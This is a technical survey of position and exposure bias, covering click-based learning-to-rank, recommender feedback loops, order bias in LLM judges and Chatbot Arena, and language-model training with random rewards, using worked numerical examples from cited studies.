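*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for recovering relevance from clicks. It uses a graph in which each point is a position and two points are connected if the same item has appeared in both. The clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if every point can be reached from every other.

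Suppose a fitted model matches all the click rates but overestimates examination at one position by a factor of two. It must then underestimate the relevance of every item shown there by the same factor. If one of those items also appeared at another position, the model must overestimate examination there by a factor of two as well. If shared items link all the positions, directly or through other positions, every relevance estimate is off by the same factor and the items are still ranked correctly. If the positions fall into separate groups with no items in common, each group can have its own factor, and items from different groups may be ranked in the wrong order.

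A page with K separate groups needs only K − 1 swaps to connect them. If items move around within the top five positions and within the bottom five, but never between the two, a single swap is enough. The platform still has to show the swapped item many times, and some swaps are much more informative than others. In a formula that Chen and colleagues derive, the number of showings needed is proportional to

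1 ÷ (r e_1) + 1 ÷ (r e_2) − 2.

Suppose a swap moves an item with a relevance of 0.2 from a position everyone looks at to one that fewer readers look at. The swap needs about eight times as many showings if only 5% of readers look at the new position as it does if half of them do.

When swapping is impossible, Chen and colleagues suggest merging, or assuming that two similar positions get equal attention. In a simulation with two unconnected groups, a two-tower model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with true relevance. The correlation rose to 1.00 after a swap and to 0.975 after merging. The model predicted clicks almost perfectly even before either fix, so checking only its click predictions would not have revealed the errors in its relevance estimates.

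Real logs can also fail the test. Chen and colleagues examined TianGong-ST, a large set of search logs, treating each combination of position and result type as a separate condition. The 20,704 conditions fell into 2,900 unconnected groups. A model that includes more detail about how results appeared on the page can describe attention better, but it needs many more connections to separate attention from relevance.

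### Similar items instead of swaps

Most rankers predict relevance from features, such as how well the words of a page match the search, rather than learning it separately for each item. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that predicting from features can make swaps unnecessary. If an item at the second position has nearly the same features as one at the first, and similar features always mean similar relevance, the difference in their click rates must come from position.

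This works less well as the number of features grows, because two items are less likely to be similar in all of them. It is also harder if attention depends on more than position. For example, with five positions, three types of content and two kinds of device, there are 30 combinations to connect.

### How a good ranking can spoil the next model

Earlier studies found that two-tower models performed worse as the logging policy that supplied their clicks improved. This is worrying for companies, which constantly improve their rankings. A lack of swaps does not fully explain the decline, because it was gradual, and data are either sufficient to identify a model or not.

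Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that the logging policy makes no difference if the data identify the model and the model is correctly specified, meaning it can match the true click rate of every item at every position. A policy that shows some items more often gives them more weight in training, but this has no effect because the model already fits every item.

A misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and the logging policy affects where. Suppose results with a photo have a relevance of 0.2 and those without have 0.1, and every reader looks at the first position but only half look at the second. The policy always puts a result with a photo first and one without second, which gives click rates of 20% and 5%. A two-tower model with no information about photos cannot tell the results apart, so it attributes the whole difference in click rates to position. It estimates the probability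 of examination at the second position as 0.25 instead of 0.5.

With a random order, the click rates would have been 15% and 7.5%, and the model's estimate would have been 0.5. With photos always second, both rates would have been 10%, and the estimate would have been 1, as if everyone looked at both positions. A policy can therefore distort the estimates whether its ranking is good or bad, if it orders items by something the model doesn't include.

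To test the theory, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke simulated clicks on data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with 31,531 searches and 136 features for each result. They set the effect of position so that the odds of a click at position k were 1/k of the odds at the top. The logging policy was a neural network trained on relevance ratings, and in some runs it ordered results randomly in a chosen share of sessions. They trained each two-tower model on a million sessions and compared its estimates of position bias with the true values.

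Correctly specified models that used features recovered the true values even when the policy never varied its order. A model with a separate relevance for each result needed some random rankings, as the theory predicts. The researchers then created three kinds of misspecification:

- They trained a linear model on clicks that depended on the features in a nonlinear way.
- They gave the model only 100 of the 136 features that the policy used.
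- They let the policy sort results directly by expert ratings, which the features cannot fully predict.

In all three cases, the estimates became less accurate as the ranking became less random. They were slightly wrong even when every ranking was random, because the models could not fit the clicks exactly.

Some of the earlier studies had also sorted results by expert ratings. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke replaced the ratings with a trained model's predictions, the decline in ranking performance became much smaller. The decline therefore came partly from how researchers had built their simulations, although a company can create the same problem if it ranks results by business rules that the next model's inputs don't capture.

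Their main advice is to fix the misspecification, for instance by adding the missing features. Engineers can look for misspecification by checking whether a model's prediction errors depend on where the logging policy placed the items. But adding features makes similar items harder to find, which may leave the model unidentified.

If some misspecification remains, they suggest weighting each showing by one over the probability that the policy would put that item in that position. Unlike weighting by examination, which corrects for whether readers looked, this corrects for where items appeared. If the policy put the photo first 90% of the time, weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 would bring the click rates back to 15% and 7.5%. In the simulations, the weights removed the policy's influence whenever it showed some random rankings, but they could not help when the order was fixed. They also did not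 remove the error from misspecification itself.

### Tests on real search data

The Chinese search engine Baidu released data on 1.2 billion search sessions, which let researchers test these methods on real clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used part of the data to train models with and without corrections for position, then compared the models' rankings with expert ratings for 6,985 searches.

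Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar results, with a strong advantage for the top positions. The corrections that predict clicks directly all made those predictions more accurate. They did not consistently improve the rankings. For models built on ready-made features, the gains were small or absent. For language models trained from scratch on the clicks, the results varied a great deal:

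| What the model learned to predict | Correction for position | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on each result separately | None | 7.25 |
| Clicks on each result separately | Two-tower | 7.46 |
| Clicks on each result separately | Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 |
| Clicks relative to other results on the page | None | 8.48 |
| Clicks relative to other results on the page | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 |
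| Clicks relative to other results on the page | Dual learning | 7.80 |

Dual learning alternates between estimating examination and relevance. The score is higher when results with good ratings are near the top. BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords, ranked results better than any of the models trained on clicks. The best of these models had no correction, and one of the corrected models scored lower than a random order, which scores about 6.7.

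These results show that a company can't assume a model that explains clicks better will produce a ranking that experts prefer. They don't show that the corrections failed to recover what readers wanted to click. Experts may value different things from people in the middle of a search, and only 12.7% of the searches the experts rated appeared in the training data. The experts also rated results from the top 1,000 candidates, while the models had learned only from the top ten.

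Testing on live users avoids the disagreement with experts. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) reports live tests of position dropout, which hides an item's position from the model in a random share of training examples. Hiding 15% of positions worked best in offline tests, but position dropout brought no significant gain in any live test.

A reaction can also depend on the viewer's habits, as well as on the item and its position. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, found that Instagram's predictions of likes correlated at 0.69 with how often the viewer usually gives likes. They kept the original prediction in the ranking score and added a separate term for how far it exceeded the viewer's usual rate, or a similar baseline. In live tests, using both terms did better than using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons. A platform may therefore do better to give such an influence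 a separate weight than to remove it completely. The tests measured user behavior, not how accurately either term estimates appeal.

### Confounding from ordinary engineering

Merkov and colleagues simulated a team that dropped a feature to save work. They argue that A/B tests and the division of work between teams can also leave a model without information that the ranking used.

Suppose a company tests an old model, which doesn't use photos, against a new one that does, and trains both on the combined logs. Half of the data then comes from the new model, which chose items partly by their photos. The old model cannot account for this, so it mispredicts which items readers like. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the old model's click rate stayed lower for as long as the test ran. The company would therefore overestimate the value of using photos. Training each model only on its own logs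 removes the error but leaves each with less data.

A similar error can arise when one team predicts clicks, another predicts sales after a click, and each chooses its own features. The system picks items using both predictions, so each model learns from choices that depended on features it does not have. Merkov and colleagues recommend training one model on all the features and then using it to find the best policy that the separate systems can carry out. This requires the teams to coordinate, which dividing the work was supposed to avoid.

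Even a complete record of the ranking would omit some influences on readers. Zongyu Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives the example of a user's salary, which may influence both which products they look at and how they rate them. If the platform does not observe salary, inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation are biased, even with propensities estimated perfectly from the available data. Li's method estimates how large this hidden influence could be for each user and item, and trains a model to do well in the worst case. It cannot recover the missing information, and its estimates of the possible error depend on further assumptions.

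### Retraining on the ranker's own choices

These errors matter more when a company retrains its model on clicks that the model's own rankings produced. Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.2 and starts in the first position, where every reader looks. Item B has a relevance of 0.3 but starts in the second position, where only half of readers look. Readers click A 20% of the time and B 15%, so a ranker that learns from raw clicks will keep A first, and each new day of clicks will favor A again. B would need a relevance above 0.4 to overtake A.

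With the correct examination probability, the ranker would put B first after one round. If the probability for the second position is set too low, at 25%, the ranker overcorrects. It estimates B's relevance as 0.6 and moves B to the top. A then gets a click rate of 10% in the second position, so the ranker estimates A's relevance as 0.4 and moves A back to the top. If the ranker uses only the latest data, the two items will keep swapping places.

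*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) warns that models trained on biased clicks will perpetuate the bias and may amplify it. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the possible effects of such training over two years. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, and retrained eight kinds of recommender every month on the choices of simulated users. The share of choices that users took from the recommendations varied between runs, from none to all.

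On the Amazon data, following recommendations usually concentrated purchases on fewer products. The recommender SpectralCF had the strongest effect, with a Gini coefficient of sales of 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did. The coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. Another recommender, ItemKNN, also increased sales of less popular products. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm, so a feedback loop does not necessarily concentrate consumption on a few items.

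Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's choices became less varied over time, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But the same decline occurred when users ignored the recommendations completely. Of the items that simulated users considered on their own, 80% came from overall bestsellers or their own past choices, which could narrow their choices without any recommender. The differences between runs with more and less use of recommendations are better evidence of the loop's effect, but they still combine the effects of recommending and retraining. Separating the two would require a recommender that never learned from the new choices.

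Few researchers test whether a correction still works after several rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods without updating the model. In their own review, they screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy in a live experiment or a simulation with repeated updates. About a quarter of these measured both fairness and performance. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which methods that initially reduced bias failed to do so in the long run.

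### What randomisation costs

A platform can break the loop by sometimes showing items in random positions, but readers then get worse rankings. Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.2, item B has a relevance of 0.1, and half of readers look at the second position. The usual order brings 0.25 clicks per page, and the reverse order brings 0.20. If the platform already knows A's click rate at the top, it needs about 22,500 swapped pages to estimate the second position's examination rate with a standard error of 0.01. It would lose about 1,125 clicks by showing those pages.

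That is very little for a large search engine. Moving a good item from the top to the tenth position does more harm per page, and the platform needs more pages because fewer readers look that far down. The platform can instead swap items in neighbouring positions and multiply the results, but the errors then build up along the list. Chen and colleagues argue that their method would spare readers many unnecessary swaps, though they did not measure the effect on real users.

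Some methods try to avoid extra randomisation. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues used search results that had already appeared in several positions on Baidu. This does not change what readers see, but the researchers acknowledge that the positions probably changed for reasons the data do not include, such as the context of the search. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage correction that worked in tests with both fixed and randomised rankings. With a fixed ranking, any such method has to rely on similar items in different positions or on assumptions about how people click.

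Knowing how many readers look at each position also doesn't help with an item the platform has never shown. For such an item, a doubly robust estimator relies entirely on the model's prediction, and the platform has to show the item to find out whether the prediction is right. The rule in X's code that lifts posts by little-known authors provides such exposure, though not at random. If a platform gives 1% of its views to unproven items that are half as appealing as the usual ones, it loses 0.5% of its clicks. This loss continues because new items arrive every day.

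## Training language models on feedback they were positioned to receive

Developers train language models on people's votes, other models' verdicts and scores from automatic checkers. An output can earn a reward only if it reaches the judge, and an earlier step selects and orders the outputs that do. Training changes the model itself, so the model can learn from a score without reading it, whereas an agent on Moltbook has to read its score to learn from it.

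### Which answer comes first

Much of this feedback consists of comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model,

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)),

where θ_i is the quality of answer i. If the order of the answers matters, the model needs a position term b. When i appears first,

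P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j + b)).

A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b the second. *DIAL* (2026) traces such terms to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

Suppose two language models are equally good and b is 0.4. The answer shown first wins 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4), or 60%, of the comparisons. If one model always comes first, a developer who leaves out b will conclude that its θ is 0.4 higher. On the Elo scale, which chess ratings and many AI leaderboards use, that is 400 × 0.4 ÷ ln 10, or about 70 points. More comparisons in the same order would not help, because they measure only the sum of b and the difference in quality. Position and quality are also impossible to separate for two search results that never change places.

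Comparing each pair in both orders separates the difference in quality from the advantage of coming first, b. The log-odds that i wins are θ_i − θ_j + b when it comes first and θ_i − θ_j − b when it comes second. Their average is the difference in quality, and half their difference is b. In the example, each model wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so the models are equal in quality.

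Some model judges have biases much larger than 0.4. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated b for three models that judged pairs of summaries in both orders. It was about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, so all three favoured the second summary. Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once.

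*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports how often LLM judges failed to reverse their verdicts when the two answers in a pair swapped positions, across 1,120 pairs. The rate was 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Position bias does not explain all of these failures, because a judge that chose at random would fail half the time, or two-thirds of the time if it could also declare a tie. Only Llama3-8B's rate is too high for random choice to explain.

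Order also affects people's choices, at least when they are skimming. In the Reddit screenshot experiment, a low position reduced the log-odds of choosing a post by about 0.5 but did not affect how people rated it. Human judges who read both answers carefully may therefore have less position bias, though tired judges may skim.

According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), model judges show the most position bias when two answers are close in quality. The formula predicts this even with a constant b. When b is 0.4, a 50% chance of winning rises to 60%, but a 95% chance rises only to 97%.

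If the developer randomises the order but pools the results without estimating b, equal models still come out equal, but unequal ones look too similar. Suppose the true difference in quality is 1 and the judge has a bias of 2.35 towards one position. The better model wins 97% of the time in the favoured position and 21% in the other. Its average win rate of 59% suggests a difference of only 0.35. *OSCAR* (2026) gives a similar calculation, in which leaving out the position term makes a judge seem about half as sensitive to quality as it is. Adjusting for position in real data also changed which model came top of a leaderboard.

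### Which models get to answer

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site chooses the models for each "battle" and ranks them with a Bradley-Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the site chose each company's models between January and March 2025. The busiest models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

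Extra battles give a company more data but do not directly raise its model's score, which depends on how often the model wins and against which opponents. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every question the model has to answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data are useful partly because questions recur. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

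To see what a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested the versions on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

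| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. The experiment does not show that visitors' votes caused the gain. A company that ignored every vote could still benefit from exposure by learning what people ask on the Arena and training its model on similar questions.

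The experiment also compares having Arena data with having none, but the companies differ in how much they have. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30%, so a company that already has plenty may benefit much less from getting more. Singh and colleagues still consider their estimate conservative, because they had limited data and did not tune the training.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the 112% figure comes from a fixed set of questions judged by a model, with no human votes. This is a fair objection to applying the figure to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

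LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. This may explain the unequal sampling without any favouritism, but it also creates a feedback loop. A model with a high score appears in more battles, which give its company more data, and that data can help the company's next model score higher. This is a slow form of visibility-driven amplification, and it could happen even if the site treated every company alike.

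Part of the dispute over open models comes from how they are defined. LMArena says they account for 40.9% of the Arena and that Singh and colleagues had put them at 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models from Singh and colleagues' estimates brings the total to 38.6%.

Companies can also gain from selection without any model learning anything. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and a company that publishes only its best result will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena correctly replies that chance can explain the gap because the margins of error overlap, but a company exploits chance when it picks the best of many scores. With margins of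 about ±20 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

### Rewards without an audience

Much of the training that improves models at mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This process has no readers, voters or ranked feed, so the comparison with likes is only an analogy, in which how often the model produces an output corresponds to exposure. The model cannot be rewarded for an output it never produces, however good that output would be.

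Suppose the model chooses output a with probability

π_a = e^(z_a) ÷ Σ_b e^(z_b).

This is called a softmax policy, and training adjusts the numbers z. When the model produces output b and receives reward r_b, the basic policy-gradient method changes z_b in proportion to r_b(1 − π_b) and every other z_a in proportion to −r_b π_a. Since the model produces b with probability π_b, the expected change in z_a is proportional to

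π_a r_a − π_a Σ_b π_b r_b = π_a (r_a − r̄) = π_a A_a.

Here r̄ is the model's average reward, and A_a, called the advantage, is how far the reward for a exceeds it.

Say a model solves a problem by one correct method 40% of the time and by another correct method 4% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.44, so both methods have an advantage of 0.56. The expected update, which is probability times advantage, is 0.224 for the common method and 0.022 for the rare one. The common method gets ten times the update although it is no better, just as a post with ten times the views of an equally good one gets ten times the likes. Adding these updates to the methods' logits makes the model use the common method about 12 times as often as the rare one, up from 10.

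The analogy is limited because an output's frequency multiplies its advantage, not its reward. Training therefore pushes down a worse-than-average output harder when it is common, but extra exposure can only add to a post's likes.

Some methods correct for how often the model produces each output. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an update that divides by the output's probability, as inverse propensity weighting divides by the probability that a reader looked at an item. The expected update for each output then depends only on its advantage. But a very rare output will still be missing from most batches, and weighting cannot correct for an output that was never sampled.

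Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% probability of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Earlier training that made the quotation more likely led to quick success, and training that suppressed it led to failure. Partial credit for near misses can get around the problem, because the model then receives useful rewards before it produces the whole quotation.

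### Random rewards that raised test scores

Random rewards should teach the model nothing on average, because every output has an expected advantage of zero, and therefore an expected update of zero, however common it is. Common outputs receive more rewards by chance than rare ones, but they also receive more zeros.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward that was randomly 1 or 0 for each answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards mostly improved little or got worse.

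Shao and colleagues think that the training strengthened the model's useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, which it could not run. It was right in 61% of these answers and in 28% of the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

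Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards could strengthen a habit through clipping in their training algorithm, GRPO. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing up the probability of a token, which is a word or part of a word, once it has risen by 20% in a round of training. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore gain ten percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. This favours what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance.

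Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the algorithm matters. Random rewards left the same model's performance flat with two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely than GRPO, while with GRPO performance rose in one run and fell in another. In a simple problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start.

Chen and colleagues disagree about clipping. In their runs, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs because it compares only absolute sizes. The unclipped part averages out to zero when rewards are random, while even a small correction can build up over hundreds of steps if it keeps pushing in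 the same direction.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of a model's G attempts are correct, they calculate the expected damage as n(G − n) ÷ G. For 16 attempts, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the formula measures the loss compared with rewarding exactly the correct answers, and that loss equals everything those rewards would have taught. The formula can explain why a strong model has little to lose, but not why the model improves.

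### Memory, weak baselines and luck

The model may also have seen the test problems in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), when the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended, training on their substitutes for the true reward changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

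Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how good the models were before training. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the format the test expected. For example, if the baseline were the 64.4% scored with the Python prompt instead of 49.4%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to about 6.

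However, memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. The version saved at the end of the main training phase started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. A version saved shortly after the next phase began started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

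This last result is much less stable than the average suggests. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended close to where they started, and the standard error of the average gain is about ten points. It was also the best result among 12 versions from that phase. Of the others, only two gained more than ten points on average from random rewards, and the worst lost 11.8 points.

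Mao and colleagues also held the analogue of exposure fixed by saving a set of answers with random rewards and training both versions of the model on it. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with another, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 for the earlier version. Differences in what the models produced during training cannot explain this, because both learned from identical answers. What a model had already learned must have affected how it responded to them.

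Clay and colleagues add that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems can strengthen answers the model already tends to get right, but on a broad mix of prompts they make its outputs more random and its performance worse. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the dispute is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Comparing the true reward with a random one

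Whatever the explanation, these experiments suggest a useful control. A developer can train one copy of a model with the true reward and another with a random reward, keeping the problems, algorithm and number of steps the same. Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of everything else carries no information about which answers are correct. Any gain it produces must come from other parts of the training, so

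effect of the reward's content = gain with true reward − gain with random reward.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the apparent gain. For OLMo-2 at the end of its main training phase, it is 79.5 − 4.3 = 75.2 points, nearly all of the apparent gain. A developer who looked only at the gain with the true reward could not tell which kind of model they had.

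The difference between the gains from correct and random rewards can understate what correct rewards teach. If random rewards are enough to make a model use its best method, correct rewards may also teach it to use that method, because the method produces correct answers, but the subtraction removes this effect. The 7.7 points are what correct rewards added beyond the gain from random ones.

The random reward should also produce updates of about the same size. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, so a problem produces no update when every attempt gets the same reward. If a model is right 95% of the time, 16 attempts will all be correct on 44% of problems, but 16 rewards set by coin flips will almost never all be the same. A better control would shuffle the true rewards among the attempts at each problem, much as Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the scores of Moltbook posts.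 This keeps the number of rewards the same but breaks their link with the correct attempts. However, shuffling uses the checker to decide which problems produce an update, so Mao and colleagues' proof does not cover it.

Several runs of each kind are necessary, because one lucky run with random rewards could make the true reward look useless. The test problems should also be newer than the model.

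A developer who trains a model on likes can adapt the control by replacing each post's likes with a random number based only on its views. If readers like 10% of the posts they see, a post with 1,000 views would get about 100 likes and one with 200 views about 20. A model trained on these numbers can learn which posts the platform showed widely, but not which ones readers preferred when they saw them. If it writes as many jokes as a model trained on the real likes, the developer has no evidence that readers wanted the jokes.
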